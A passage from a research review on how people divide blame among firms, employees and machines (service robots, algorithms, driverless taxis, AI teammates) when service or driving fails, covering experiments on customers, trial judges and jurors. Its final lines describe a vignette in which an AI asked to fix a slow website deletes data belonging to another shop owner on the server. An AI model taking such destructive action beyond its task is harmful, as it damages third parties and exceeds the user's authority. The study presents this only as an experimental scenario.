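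In *Robots or frontline employees?*, Belanche, Casaló and colleagues (2020) had people rate the company's and the server's responsibility separately. In the first experiment, 331 Americans read about a hotel reception where either an employee or Pepper, a humanoid robot, served them well or badly. Averaged over good and bad service, they rated the hotel's responsibility 4.35 on a five-point scale with the robot and 4.12 with the employee.

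When failed and good service were analyzed separately, the difference was reliable only after failure (4.42 against 4.12, about a third of a standard deviation). The difference after good service (4.28 against 4.13) could be chance. However, a direct test did not show that failure widened the gap. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a company gets a modest extra share of responsibility when it uses a robot, but only weakly supports the idea that this share grows when the service fails.

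A second experiment tested how 229 people responded to a waiter's failure in a restaurant. On average, they rated the company's responsibility at 3.63 when the waiter was human, 3.84 when it was a robot described as able to analyse and learn, and 3.99 when it was a robot described as just repeating routines. Only the difference between the routine robot and the human was statistically significant.

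Participants held the hotel's robot less responsible for a failure than the employee, but most of that difference did not go to the hotel. They gave the robot 0.86 points less responsibility, and gave the hotel only 0.30 points more when the robot failed. Moral blame, unlike the percentages a jury assigns, does not have to add up to a fixed total. The questions also asked participants to choose between the hotel and "other causes", so the answers may reflect what people think caused the event more than how angry they are.

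After bad service at the hotel, customers also thought a repeat was more likely with the robot (6.21 out of 7) than with the employee (5.68). People assume that a robot will do the same thing until somebody reprograms it, while an employee may do better the next day. In the restaurant, customers rated a repeat most likely with the routine robot (6.25), less likely with the robot that could learn (5.94), and least likely with the human waiter (5.43). Belanche and colleagues advise firms to tell customers when a robot learns from its mistakes. This may backfire, because in Srinivasan and Abi's Twitter experiment people judged the brand more harshly when they knew the algorithm could learn.

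*The blame shift* (Ryoo, Jeon and Kim, 2024) also reports that robot failures lead people to hold service firms more accountable. *May robots be held responsible for service failure and recovery?* compared a person, a human-like robot and a machine-like robot in two experiments. Customers held the firm more responsible for the failure the less human the server was, and those who blamed the firm were less forgiving. When a person fixed the problem, customers credited that person, but when a robot did, they gave more of the credit to the firm, which made them more forgiving. A company that uses robots may therefore lose more from a failure and gain more from fixing it.

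### One failure counts against other machines

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants, on whether people who hear of one failure in a government service expect others. In the first, 205 people read a version of a real news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to get it wrong. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

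The result held in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked in technology. The gap in the main experiments ranged from about a third to two thirds of a standard deviation. The researchers attribute it to people seeing algorithms as all alike. In one experiment, 502 participants rated algorithms that do such work 5.60 out of 7 for similarity to one another, and people who do it 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for the gap in expected errors. When the researchers told another group that different contractors had built the states' algorithms, and that these had little in common, the gap disappeared. A general dislike of algorithms is therefore an unlikely explanation, since this information should not have changed it.

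People also said they would act on these expectations. Among 201 people who were pregnant or had a child under 18, those who had read about an algorithm's failure in another state were about half a standard deviation less inclined to apply for family benefits if an algorithm ran the scheme in their own state. The largest effect came from a study of trust in police departments that watched for child abuse. After a failure elsewhere, trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 when the department used an algorithm for this and 4.02 when it used a person. But every participant in that study read about a failure, so some of the gap may come from a general reluctance to leave such a job to software.

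None of the 13 experiments involved a company's customers. Longoni and colleagues expect the same pattern with chatbots and other automated services. They mention the electronics chain Best Buy, which hired a company whose algorithm wrongly barred customers from returning goods. A class action followed against Best Buy and other companies that had automated their refund policies.

If the pattern does hold for companies, then when one driverless taxi hits a pedestrian, passengers may also avoid other companies' driverless cars. The first company has no reason to count its competitors' losses, so it would spend less on safety than is best for the industry as a whole. Its own loss may also be larger than after a human driver's mistake, since the rest of its fleet probably runs the same software.

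### Why the results differ

Srinivasan and Abi's participants blamed an algorithm less than they blamed employees, and Belanche and colleagues' participants likewise held a robot less responsible than a receptionist. The findings about the company disagree, but the researchers measured different things. If a failure makes people less angry, the company may lose less goodwill overall even when it bears a larger share of the responsibility.

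Customers' anger about a past failure also differs from their fear of another. A passenger might resent a taxi company less if its software caused a crash than if its driver was texting, yet be more reluctant to get into its cars. The experiments mostly fit this distinction. People who donated through the retailer or sent career tips to the website were lenient, and they ran no risk from the algorithm that had erred. People who imagined applying for benefits would have had to depend on an algorithm, and they were reluctant to apply.

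One of Srinivasan and Abi's experiments is an exception. The participants' own online task broke off, and they were more willing to start again after reading that an algorithm, rather than a person, had failed, though they stood to lose only a few more minutes.

Severity probably matters too, though the evidence is indirect. *Off the Mark* (Mueller, Kuester and von Janda, 2022) reports four studies of AI errors. Severe errors drew negative reactions whatever their type, while people judged minor breaches of social norms less harshly than minor technical faults. The studies did not compare AI errors with mistakes by employees, so they cannot show whether excess blame for AI grows with the harm. *When chatbots cause trouble* compared chatbots with human agents in three experiments on restaurant bookings and medical appointments, and names the importance of the service as one factor that shapes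 customers' reactions. None of the customer experiments described here asked participants to read about a death, so the leniency they found may not extend to one.

Another difference is whether people think about the machine's motives or the firm's. Garvey and colleagues point out that a machine has no motives to resent, but customers may see the firm's choice to use one as selfish. *Robots with Hearts* (Bhoumik, Fang and Igarashi, 2025) reviews experiments by Castelo and colleagues in which people rated coffee-shop service lower when a robot provided it, because they thought the company wanted to increase profit and cut costs rather than improve service. The paper's four experiments found that people also think worse of a brand that gives the caring work to an AI and the mechanical work to its staff. They consider this division of work unethical, especially in a small company.

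Participants in most of the failure experiments did not learn why the company used a machine. They learned that an algorithm at Fiat Chrysler had made a mistake, for example, but not whether the company had dismissed the engineers who used to check the design. A report of a real taxi crash might well mention that the company had just laid off 400 drivers. Testing whether such a detail removes the leniency would be easy and would be the most useful addition to these experiments.

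The effect of human-likeness also remains unsettled. *To Err Is Human(-oid)* found that customers were more dissatisfied when a human-like robot handled them badly than when a machine-like one did, because they had expected more warmth from it. This fits Srinivasan and Abi's result with the program Charles. But *May robots be held responsible for service failure and recovery?* found that the firm takes more of the blame when the robot looks less human. *Call it robot* found that calling a self-service machine a "robot" made people see more agency in it and judge it more kindly after a failure. A firm therefore cannot safely assume that either a human-like or a machine-like design will protect it.

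### Promising more human supervision

After a machine fails, firms often promise that people will watch it more closely. Srinivasan and Abi tested that promise with 368 people, again using the Fiat Chrysler recall. When an algorithm had caused the defect, participants rated the brand 4.13 if the company promised more supervision by managers and 4.71 if it promised more supervision by technology. They advise companies not to publicise human supervision after an algorithm's error.

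In the other half of the experiment, where employees had caused the defect, the order reversed, with more supervision by managers scoring 4.63 and more technology 4.15. Participants may simply have preferred the remedy that matched the cause. If so, the promise of human supervision did badly because it did not seem to fix the algorithm, and a company might do better by explaining how its supervisors would catch the algorithm's errors.

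In an experiment by Longoni and colleagues, people who had read about an algorithm's failure in Michigan thought errors in Ohio were less likely if a person would make the final decision there. They rated the likelihood of errors at 5.39 if an algorithm would decide, but at 4.30 if it would only assist the person. The lower rating was no higher than the 4.60 given by people who had read about a human failure and were judging another human. However, the participants were predicting errors, not assigning blame, and they assumed that the person would really decide. A firm could reassure people just as well by having a supervisor approve whatever the machine recommends.

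### A general preference for human service

Recent meta-analyses mostly find that customers prefer people to machines. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) combined 468 results from 95 articles with 82,751 participants and found that customers responded less favourably to AI agents on average. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026) reports that customers still tend to react more negatively to automated agents.

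*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) pooled a larger set of experiments on robots, chatbots and algorithms. According to Werner, in *Robots at Your Service*, the analysis covered 327 studies and nearly 282,000 participants, and customers in many settings responded to the technology more favorably than people often assume.

These averages cover automated service in general, not only its failures, so they do not measure excess blame. A customer who prefers talking to a person may leave a company whose chatbot works perfectly. In the accident model, that loss is part of the cost of running the machine, which the firm bears every day, while excess blame is added only when something goes wrong. The two can have opposite signs, since customers might mildly dislike a company's chatbot and still forgive the company more readily when the chatbot loses their booking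 than when an employee does.

### From ratings to lost sales

The accident model includes a multiplier, *m*, on a firm's penalty when a machine is at fault. Srinivasan and Abi's preliminary test comes closest to providing an estimate of *m*, because it included companies that had made no mistake. The mistake lowered the investment company's score by 1.00 point when a program made it and by 1.68 points when a manager did. If lost sales were proportional to lost points, *m* would be about 0.6. In the worked example, the firm would automate at that value even though the machine would hurt more people than its staff would.

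But nobody has shown that such scores predict sales, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. People who think slightly worse of a taxi company may keep using it because it is cheap or the only one available, and others may switch without thinking any worse of it because a rival's app is easy to open. Participants answered minutes after reading the story, and most were members of online panels who had never been customers of the company. The experiments with real money asked for charity donations of at most $5, a much smaller decision than choosing whom to trust with a pension.

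The scenarios also hold constant what people hear about a failure, which varies in real life. Every participant learned whether a machine was involved, but real customers may never find out, especially if the firm prefers to hide it. Every participant also read exactly one story. If newspapers cover a driverless car's crash more widely than a human driver's, the company could lose more customers even though each reader is more forgiving. Vignette experiments miss this effect because they measure how each person reacts to a failure but not how many people hear of it.

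In Huang's study, customers of the personalised AI were as dissatisfied as those of the human travel agent but less willing to say so to others. Some of them would presumably book elsewhere next time without saying anything, so a company that judged the damage by what people said about it would underestimate how much business it had lost because of its software.

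## Experiments on judges and the public when a machine acted alone

The customer experiments mostly concerned lost money, missed bookings and bad service, but judges and juries also decide what firms must pay for injuries. Rachlinski and Wistrich, a law professor and a retired federal magistrate judge, ran the closest test of whether firms have to pay more when a machine causes the injury. They asked 967 trial judges about a taxi company that owned both self-driving cars and cars with drivers. The judges treated the company more harshly when the car drove itself.

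The two researchers collected the answers at judicial education conferences in the United States and Canada, before giving talks whose titles did not reveal the subject. They are confident that more than 90% of the judges present took part. Some judges divided the fault for an accident, and others set the damages for a similar one.

### Dividing the fault

In the first experiment, 531 judges from Minnesota, Texas and Ohio read about a woman who was jaywalking and glanced at her phone to check that her daughter had got home from school. Depending on the version, a flash of light off a mirrored building fooled either a human driver's eyes or a self-driving car's sensors, and the taxi hit her without braking. She had a badly sprained ankle, cuts and bruises. The judges also read that the company's human-driven and self-driving taxis had similar accident rates. They then divided 100% of the responsibility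 between the woman and the company.

On average, the judges assigned the company 52% of the fault when the taxi drove itself and 43% when a person drove it. In all three states, the woman would recover nothing if she was more at fault than the company. With the self-driving taxi, 67% of the judges assigned the company at least half of the fault, which would let her recover something, compared with 51% with the human driver.

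The judges had only two parties to choose from, and the company's share already included the driver's, so the driver's absence from the list does not explain the gap. Judges who read about a named driver may still have pictured that person, rather than a corporation, when they filled in the defendant's share.

Thirteen judges gave no usable answer, and ten of them had read about the self-driving taxi. That imbalance is probably not due to chance, but it is too small to change the result. Even if all ten had assigned the company no fault, its average share would have been about 50%, still well above 43%.

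The driver's name mattered more. In Minnesota and Texas, the researchers named the human driver Brad, Bonnie or DeShawn to suggest a white man, a white woman or a Black man.

| Who drove | Judges | Average fault given to the company | Judges who gave it at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 161 | 52% | 67% |
| Bonnie | 86 | 47% | 60% |
| DeShawn | 98 | 43% | 49% |
| Brad | 88 | 39% | 43% |

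The judges assigned the company a reliably larger share of the fault when the taxi drove itself than when Brad or DeShawn drove, but the difference from Bonnie was not reliable. They were also more likely to give the company at least half of the fault when the driver was Bonnie than when he was Brad, which Rachlinski and Wistrich attributed to sexism. The size of the excess blame therefore depends on which employee people compare the machine with. It was 13 percentage points compared with Brad and 5 compared with Bonnie, and the 5-point difference could be due to chance.

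### Setting the damages

In the second experiment, 436 other judges read about a man hit by a taxi in a crosswalk. Two years later, he still had neck stiffness, severe headaches and a numb hand. The company had accepted full liability and settled his medical bills and lost wages, so the judges only had to decide how much to award him for pain and suffering. His injuries were the same in both versions.

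| | Self-driving taxi | Taxi with a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who gave a figure | 172 | 167 |
| Mean award | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 10th percentile | $10,000 | $0 |
| 90th percentile | $1,000,000 | $750,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 9 | 21 |
| Judges who awarded $1 million or more | 23 | 15 |

The median award was the same in both versions, but the lowest and highest awards differed. Fewer judges awarded the man nothing when a machine had hit him, a difference that is barely statistically significant. More judges awarded at least $1 million in that version, but that difference could be due to chance.

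A few huge awards can distort an average, so the researchers took the fourth root of every award, which shrinks large awards far more than small ones. They then used a Tobit regression, which suits data with many zeros. They also allowed for judges from the same group giving similar answers, because average awards ranged from $118,000 among the Canadian judges to $544,000 among the New York family court judges. The difference between the two taxis remained (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about seven times in a thousand). On the fourth-root scale, the averages were 3.28 and 3.00. If the awards were in thousands of dollars, as the size of those figures suggests, they convert back to about $116,000 and $81,000.

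Missing answers are a bigger problem here than in the fault experiment. About 22% of the judges gave no figure, and many wrote that they had too little information. The proportion who gave no figure was similar for the two taxis (20% and 24%), which is reassuring, but nobody knows what those judges would have awarded.

The effect was also concentrated among judges who identified as Republicans. They awarded $365,000 on average against the self-driving taxi and $172,000 against the human-driven one, while Democrats awarded $430,000 and $409,000. The comparison included only 86 Republicans and 135 Democrats, and party made no difference in the fault experiment, so the partisan gap may not replicate.

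The company's share of the fault and the size of the award both went up. In a state with no threshold, the larger share of the fault would multiply what the company pays by 52/43, or about 1.21, which is also the multiplier at which the firm in the worked example is indifferent between the machine and its staff. The larger award would multiply it by 330/256, or about 1.29. Together they would multiply it by about 1.56 before any lost business, enough for that firm to keep its staff. This figure is rough because it combines two groups of judges and two different accidents. The mean award is the right basis for it, even though the medians were equal, because the total a company pays over many crashes depends on the average award.

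### Bias or a fair expectation

Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that the judges were biased. They list several possible psychological causes, including a preference for natural things over artificial ones, a suspicion of corporations, and betrayal aversion, the tendency to react more strongly to harm from something meant to protect people. In one experiment they cite, students awarded punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish) more often when a defective fire alarm caused a fire than when a defective refrigerator did. A car whose maker advertises its safety may provoke a similar reaction. Marchant and Bazzi (2020) expect jurors to be particularly harsh on driverless cars that rely on exotic AI, leading to larger and more frequent punitive damages.

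The researchers also take seriously the possibility that the judges in the fault experiment were reasonable. A driver can cause an accident through a moment's inattention. When a driverless car fails, the cause is probably a decision that a team of engineers made months earlier, with time to think and test. Judges can fairly hold people who had that time to a higher legal standard.

Even if the two kinds of car have similar accident rates overall, the machine may be better at some hazards and worse at others, so a judge could reasonably think that it ought to handle glare. But a judge who expected the machine to be safer in general was ignoring the stated accident rates.

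The result of the damages experiment is harder to defend as fair, since compensation for pain is supposed to depend on the pain. Rachlinski and Wistrich offer two explanations other than bias. The judges may have assumed that the self-driving taxi was going faster when it hit the man, because human drivers often brake at the last moment. The case description did not rule this out, since it omitted the phrase "without braking" used in the fault experiment, although it did describe the injuries in detail. Or the judges may have blamed the company more and punished it by raising the award, the only number they could change. Mock jurors do this too, according to research they cite. The second explanation would still count as excess blame for the company, because it would pay the larger sum whatever the judge's motive.

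One explanation can be ruled out. Judges sometimes award more against richer defendants, but the same company owned both taxis.

The judges read roughly a page of facts, and no lawyer argued for either side. At a real trial the company would present its safety record and explain why it chose the technology. That might help the company, though Rachlinski and Wistrich point to earlier research in which judges gave little credit for sensible trade-offs between cost and safety.

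### Crashes the machine did not cause

In both taxi accidents the car hit somebody, and better driving might have prevented it. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, De Freitas and colleagues asked about crashes in which the driverless car was not at fault. People still held the firm behind it liable, more so than the firm behind an ordinary car or that car's driver.

The researchers explain this as a chain of reasoning. People first notice that the person inside the driverless car was not in control. They then imagine that the person had been driving and would have braked or swerved in time. They conclude that the technology stopped the occupant from avoiding the crash, so they blame the firm that supplied it. People who distrust driverless cars are more likely to reason this way.

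Rachlinski and Wistrich also review other studies with similar findings. Liu, Du and Xu found that people judged crashes involving self-driving cars more negatively even when those cars had not caused them. Waytz and colleagues put participants in a driving simulator where another car caused an accident. Participants who had been driving blamed the other car, while those using an autonomous system blamed the system.

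This kind of blame may matter more than the kind the judges showed. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crash reports for cars that can drive without a person in certain areas, and found that these cars were seldom the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash. If that is right, most of the crashes that reach a driverless taxi company's lawyers will be ones that somebody else caused.

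The multiplier in the accident model does not describe this case well, because a taxi company normally owes nothing when another driver runs into a taxi with a careful person at the wheel, so there is nothing to multiply. Blame for crashes the company did not cause is a new cost of using a machine instead. The company can reduce this cost only by making its cars better at avoiding crashes caused by other people's mistakes, or by changing what people imagine about a crash. For instance, a stop button for passengers might make it harder to argue that the technology left them helpless.

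A button like that could also shift blame onto the passenger. Passengers in driverless cars and driverless taxis already get more blame than passengers in ordinary taxis, according to experiments in China and South Korea that Zhai reports in *Not in Control, but Liable*. Participants thought that somebody who chooses a driverless car should foresee what might happen, though they did not think that these passengers had more control over the driving. The result held whether participants imagined themselves as the passenger or judged someone else.

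### When the public blames the machine more

Most studies of the public find an effect in the same direction as the experiments on judges. In experiments by Liu and Du, participants read about crashes in semi-automated cars in which either the automated system or the human driver had made an error. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants thought the crash was more severe and less acceptable when the system was at fault, whether it injured or killed somebody. They also said the victim should get more money, which is consistent with the judges' larger awards. Liu and Du attribute these responses to feelings, since crashes caused by automation upset people more, and anger makes people assign more blame.

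*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies in which people blamed both human and automated drivers less when the situation was difficult, but blamed the automated driver more at every level of difficulty. *Humans, machines, and double standards*, a 2023 study of dilemmas in which some harm is unavoidable, found that people generally judged a human driver's action more morally acceptable than an autonomous vehicle's. One explanation it offers is that participants can imagine being the driver and having a split second to decide.

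Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, in *The Blame Game*, give a better idea of when the double standard applies. They showed 206 people in the United Kingdom six traffic emergencies, each with three possible outcomes: a near miss, a crash that damaged property, and a crash that also caused injury. Half read that a person was driving, and half that the car was fully autonomous. All rated how much the driver or system was to blame on an 11-point scale.

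On average, participants blamed the autonomous system only slightly more than the human driver, and the difference could be chance (p = 0.075). They blamed the system more when the incident did some damage, but not after a near miss. They also blamed it more in five of the six emergencies, such as a child running out between parked cars or a deer jumping onto the road. In the sixth, where passengers got off a bus and crossed the road in front of it, they blamed the human driver more.

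Zhang and colleagues suggest that people expect machines to be better at reacting and humans to be better at anticipating. A deer gives no warning, so a machine with fast reactions has no excuse. A stopped bus is a warning, and a sensible driver would slow down in case somebody steps out from behind it. A later paper, *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, reports the same five-to-one split and a follow-up experiment on the exception.

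If this is right, excess blame depends on what people believe the machine can do, and they can blame it more than a human in one accident and less in the next. The flash of light in the judges' taxi case was sudden, like the deer. Judges might have been easier on the machine if the taxi had driven too fast past a school at the end of the day. A firm that tells the public its software anticipates danger better than any human would also lose its excuse for accidents like the one at the bus stop.

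*Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles*, a 2020 study of 396 people by Pöllanen and colleagues, compared severe pedestrian crashes with milder ones and found that severity did not change how blame varied with the type of vehicle. Together with the near-miss result, this suggests that people start blaming the machine more once something has gone wrong, and that the severity of the harm matters little.

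Pöllanen and colleagues also asked about the driver or user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, the manufacturer and the government. With fully autonomous cars, participants gave the user little blame and the manufacturer and the government a lot. This is compatible with Zhai, who compared passengers in driverless cars with passengers in ordinary taxis, who get almost no blame. Pöllanen and Liu both asked about the manufacturer, which is the developer, and Zhang asked about the system. Of these experiments, only the judges' taxi case asked about a company that runs the cars as a service, and there the judges could blame only the company or the pedestrian.

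The public does not judge driverless cars harshly after every bad experience. Pozharliev, De Angelis and colleagues (2023), in *Do not put the blame on me*, found that customers were more satisfied after a poor service outcome with an autonomous vehicle than after one with a human agent, because they saw the vehicle as less competent and less to blame. Marketing researchers found the same leniency with investment advice and holidays. So the technology alone cannot explain why the judges were harsher than the customers. The difference is more likely to come from the harm, or from whether people are judging a service or an injury to somebody else.

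### Algorithms that make decisions about people

Most of these experiments are about driving. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a survey experiment on decisions about hiring and unemployment benefits. Respondents said they were more willing to take legal action over an algorithm's decision than over a person's. This agrees with the results from judges, but the difference was small, and people who say they would sue may not do so.

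Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), found the reverse in a laboratory experiment with real money at stake. People who had handed a decision to a machine escaped punishment more easily than people who had handed it to another person. The comparison fits firms well, since they too hand decisions either to people or to machines. Monetary punishment is also stronger evidence than an answer on a scale. However, the participants were punishing an individual, and people may be less forgiving of a company that automates to save on wages.

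An older study of organisations supports Feier and colleagues. Naquin and Kurtzberg reported in 2004 that people held an organisation less accountable for an accident when technology had failed than when a person had. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite this as a contrary finding.

### Whether the blame will fade

Rachlinski and Wistrich describe their driverless taxi as still science fiction, and say the differences they found might shrink or disappear if such cars work well and become common. But they also cite a warning that first impressions of automated driving could be very hard to change. Some evidence suggests that attitudes soften. In surveys by AAA, the American motoring organisation, the share of drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car fell from 78% to 63% in a year. Liu and colleagues gave 300 people a ride in a semi-automated car, and the riders' trust rose and their negative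 feelings fell. In the damages experiment, the gap between the two taxis was smaller among judges with more years on the bench, though that result was only marginally significant and concerns experience of judging, not of driverless cars.

By 2019 AAA was again reporting that three in four Americans were afraid of self-driving cars. The safety record has since become much stronger. Teoh and colleagues estimate that Waymo's driverless taxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Yet Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that good data has not brought more trust, partly because nearly all drivers think they are better than average and so compare the machine with an imaginary driver who is better than the real ones.

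News coverage probably also sustains the fear. When a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections. Nobody was hurt, but the local news covered the stoppages and a city supervisor called for a hearing. Slotkin notes that about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day. Every major news outlet covered the first death involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, but none of the other 40,200 American traffic deaths that year got that much coverage.

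A better safety record could even increase the blame for each crash. If people blame a machine more because they expect it to do better, proof that it does better gives them a sounder reason to blame it. The judges read that the two kinds of car were equally safe. A judge today could hear that the automated kind crashes a third as often, and could fairly ask why it failed this time.

A safer machine also has fewer crashes to be blamed for, and this probably matters more to the company. If a driverless fleet has 68% fewer crashes and pays 1.56 times as much for each one, the rough multiplier from the judges' answers, its total bill is 0.32 × 1.56, or about half of what the company would pay with human drivers. The multiplier would have to reach about 3.1 to cancel out the benefit of fewer crashes. Slotkin puts the reduction in serious crashes at 94%, based on Waymo's own figures, and at that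 rate the multiplier would have to reach about 17.

These sums leave out lost customers and assume that the company pays for the same proportion of its crashes as before. If juries start to hold it liable for crashes that other drivers caused, as participants in De Freitas's study were inclined to do, its costs would rise with the number of bad drivers around its cars. Excess blame is most likely to keep people in jobs where the machine is only slightly better than they are, as in the worked example.

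## Experiments in which a person and a machine share the task

Most of the driving experiments described so far involved a machine acting alone, but many firms automate only part of a job and keep a person working with the machine. For example, a driver watches the road while the car steers, a radiologist reads a scan that software has also analyzed, or a bank employee approves loans that a model has assessed. When such a pair fails, participants in experiments mostly blame the person, and they blame the machine and its maker less than if the machine had acted alone.

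### When the driver and the car both fail

Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) asked people about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a primary driver, who steered, and a secondary driver, who watched and could override the primary one. Either could be a person or a machine. In a Tesla on Autopilot, the machine steers and the person watches, while Toyota's Guardian system reverses the roles. Participants rated how much the person was to blame for the death and how far they had caused it, then did the same for either the car or the company that designed it. The researchers combined the blame and causation ratings into one score out of 100.

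In some versions only the secondary driver erred, by swerving off a safe course and into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had swerved, and treated people and machines about the same.

In other versions, the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing, so both erred. Participants blamed the person more than the machine, by about 17 points in each of the first two studies. The table gives the machine's score in these crashes.

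| Steering | Watching | Machine's score (786 participants) | Machine's score (382 participants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Machine | 68.0 | – |
| Machine | Nobody | – | 75.6 |
| Machine | Person | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| Person | Machine | 53.4 | 48.5 |

In the larger of these studies, a machine that steered at the pedestrian scored 68.0 when another machine failed to stop it and 57.2 when a person failed to stop it, though it had done the same thing in both cases.

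The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Participants blamed the person more than the machine in all five of the paper's studies, but the gap was 10.7 points in a study of 375 people, 3.6 points when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and only 2.6 points in the largest study, which had 2,000 people. A firm that expected a human monitor to take a large share of the blame would be relying on the two studies with the largest gaps.

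An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), casts doubt on the idea that people excuse the machine because they expect less of it. Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent. They also put some blame on people riding in fully automated cars, who had no part in the driving.

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado's participants, by contrast, judged a lone automated driver more harshly than a lone human one. The public may therefore blame a driverless car more than a similar car with somebody at the wheel. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve the technology and therefore the carmakers. Awad and Levine conclude that juries could fail to keep semi-autonomous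 cars safe, and that federal rules may be needed instead.

### Taking over at the last moment

A handoff is the moment when a machine passes control to a person, often because it cannot handle a situation. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery draws on decades of research showing that people perform badly after a handoff because they have stopped paying attention, lost practice and come to trust the machine too much. Avery quotes John Leonard, an MIT professor, who calls the idea of a human as a reliable backup "a fallacy". Even so, a grand jury indicted the safety driver after the Uber crash in Tempe. Avery wanted to know whether ordinary jurors would make allowances for the difficulty of taking over from a machine.

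Thirty Americans who were eligible for jury service read about 16 accidents in semi-autonomous cars. In each, the AI told the driver to take over before the crash. The accidents differed in how much recent practice the driver had, how hard the conditions were and how long the driver had been in control, which ranged from moments to half an hour or more. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0, "definitely the human driver", to 100, "definitely the AI". The average rating was 12.5, and each accident averaged below 28, including those in which the driver had only moments to react.

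Participants might have put little blame on the software because they blamed its makers instead, so Avery repeated the study with different labels at the top of the scale. The average was 12.5 for "the developers of the AI" and 15.4 for "the company that created the AI", so participants blamed the company about as little as they had blamed its software.

Another 35 people each read about one accident and answered separate questions about blame, cause and legal liability. On all of these, they put the responsibility on the driver. They also tended to agree (65.7 out of 100) that the driver's behaviour superseded any negligence by the AI and its makers. That conclusion can legally free the earlier party from liability altogether.

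Parts of the design favoured the AI. Participants first read that the AI had proven itself in testing and on real roads. They rated blame on a single scale, so they could not blame both the driver and the AI heavily. In some accidents the driver had been in control for half an hour, and blaming the driver was reasonable. None of this easily explains scores so far below 50 in the accidents where the driver had almost no time.

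People might also blame whoever acted last, whether or not a machine was involved. Avery tested this by giving 130 people a story in which a judge accepted an adviser's recommendation to set bail at $40,000, where $5,000 would have been more usual. The defendant could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the court dismissed the charges. Auditors later suspected racial bias. For half the participants the adviser was a human expert, and for the other half it was an AI. On a scale from 0 (the judge's fault) to 100 (the adviser's), the average was 46.8 with the human expert, close to an even split, and 37.6 with the AI, so participants blamed the judge more for following a machine's advice than for following a person's.

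### Taking the blame for an AI teammate

Avery explains these results by moral capacity, arguing that people do not think a machine can do wrong and so look for somebody who can. Participants in the bail study rated the moral capacity of the judge at 63.4 out of 100, the human expert at 50.5 and the AI at 17.6, and tended to find more fault with those they rated higher.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people shift responsibility in the same direction when they are the human on the team. The 1,801 participants in their four studies read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system. An internal audit found the team responsible for a mistake, but nothing in the story suggested which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility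 between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how much they gave to themselves, or to the employee they read about.

| Mistake | Participants | Whose share | Teamed with a person | Teamed with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating against applicants | 302 | Their own | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Lending more than customers could repay | 296 | Their own | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Discriminating against applicants | 601, in two groups | Their own | 45.3 | 55.6 |
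| Discriminating against applicants | (same study) | An employee's | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Falsifying customers' finances | 602, in two groups | An employee's | 51.4 | about 65 |
| Putting wrong numbers on files | (same study) | An employee's | 53.8 | 65.0 |

People usually protect themselves when sharing out blame, and participants gave themselves less than half of it when their colleague was human. When the colleague was an AI, they took 7 to 10 points more. The amount of harm the mistake caused made no reliable difference.

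Nyilasy and colleagues favour an explanation based on autonomy, in which people see an AI at work as bound by its instructions and role, and so assume that the human had the real choice. In the study that measured perceived autonomy, it accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI raised the human's share. The researchers also measured how much of a mind participants saw in the teammate, including whether it could tell right from wrong, and this accounted for none of the effect. That counts against Avery's explanation, because telling right from wrong is close to moral capacity, although the two sets of experiments used different stories and questions.

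If blame depends on autonomy, a firm could influence who is blamed by how it describes the job. It might call the software an adviser and the employee the decision-maker, even if the employee had a minute per file and almost never disagreed with the software. Nyilasy and colleagues did not test such descriptions, but they suggest that cues like human approval or override should change the effect.

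The studies were not preregistered, and all concerned loans at a bank. The bank was not an option on the scale, so the results show how people divide responsibility between the person and the machine, not how much they assign to the employer. Nyilasy and colleagues warn that misplaced responsibility can distort what an organisation learns from its failures. An employee who feels responsible for a faulty model's decisions may try harder next time, even though the model is what needs fixing.

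### Where the machine's share of the fault goes

People sometimes blame the machine itself. Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to that blame in a preregistered experiment with 199 Americans recruited online.

Each participant judged two of four stories. Every story had a victim who lost $100,000, a person who used a generative AI system, and the company that built and deployed that system.

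- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to get feedback. The system trains on it and reproduces long excerpts for strangers, and the publisher cancels the book deal.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website. It deletes data belonging to a shop owner who shares the server and had ignored advice to make backups.
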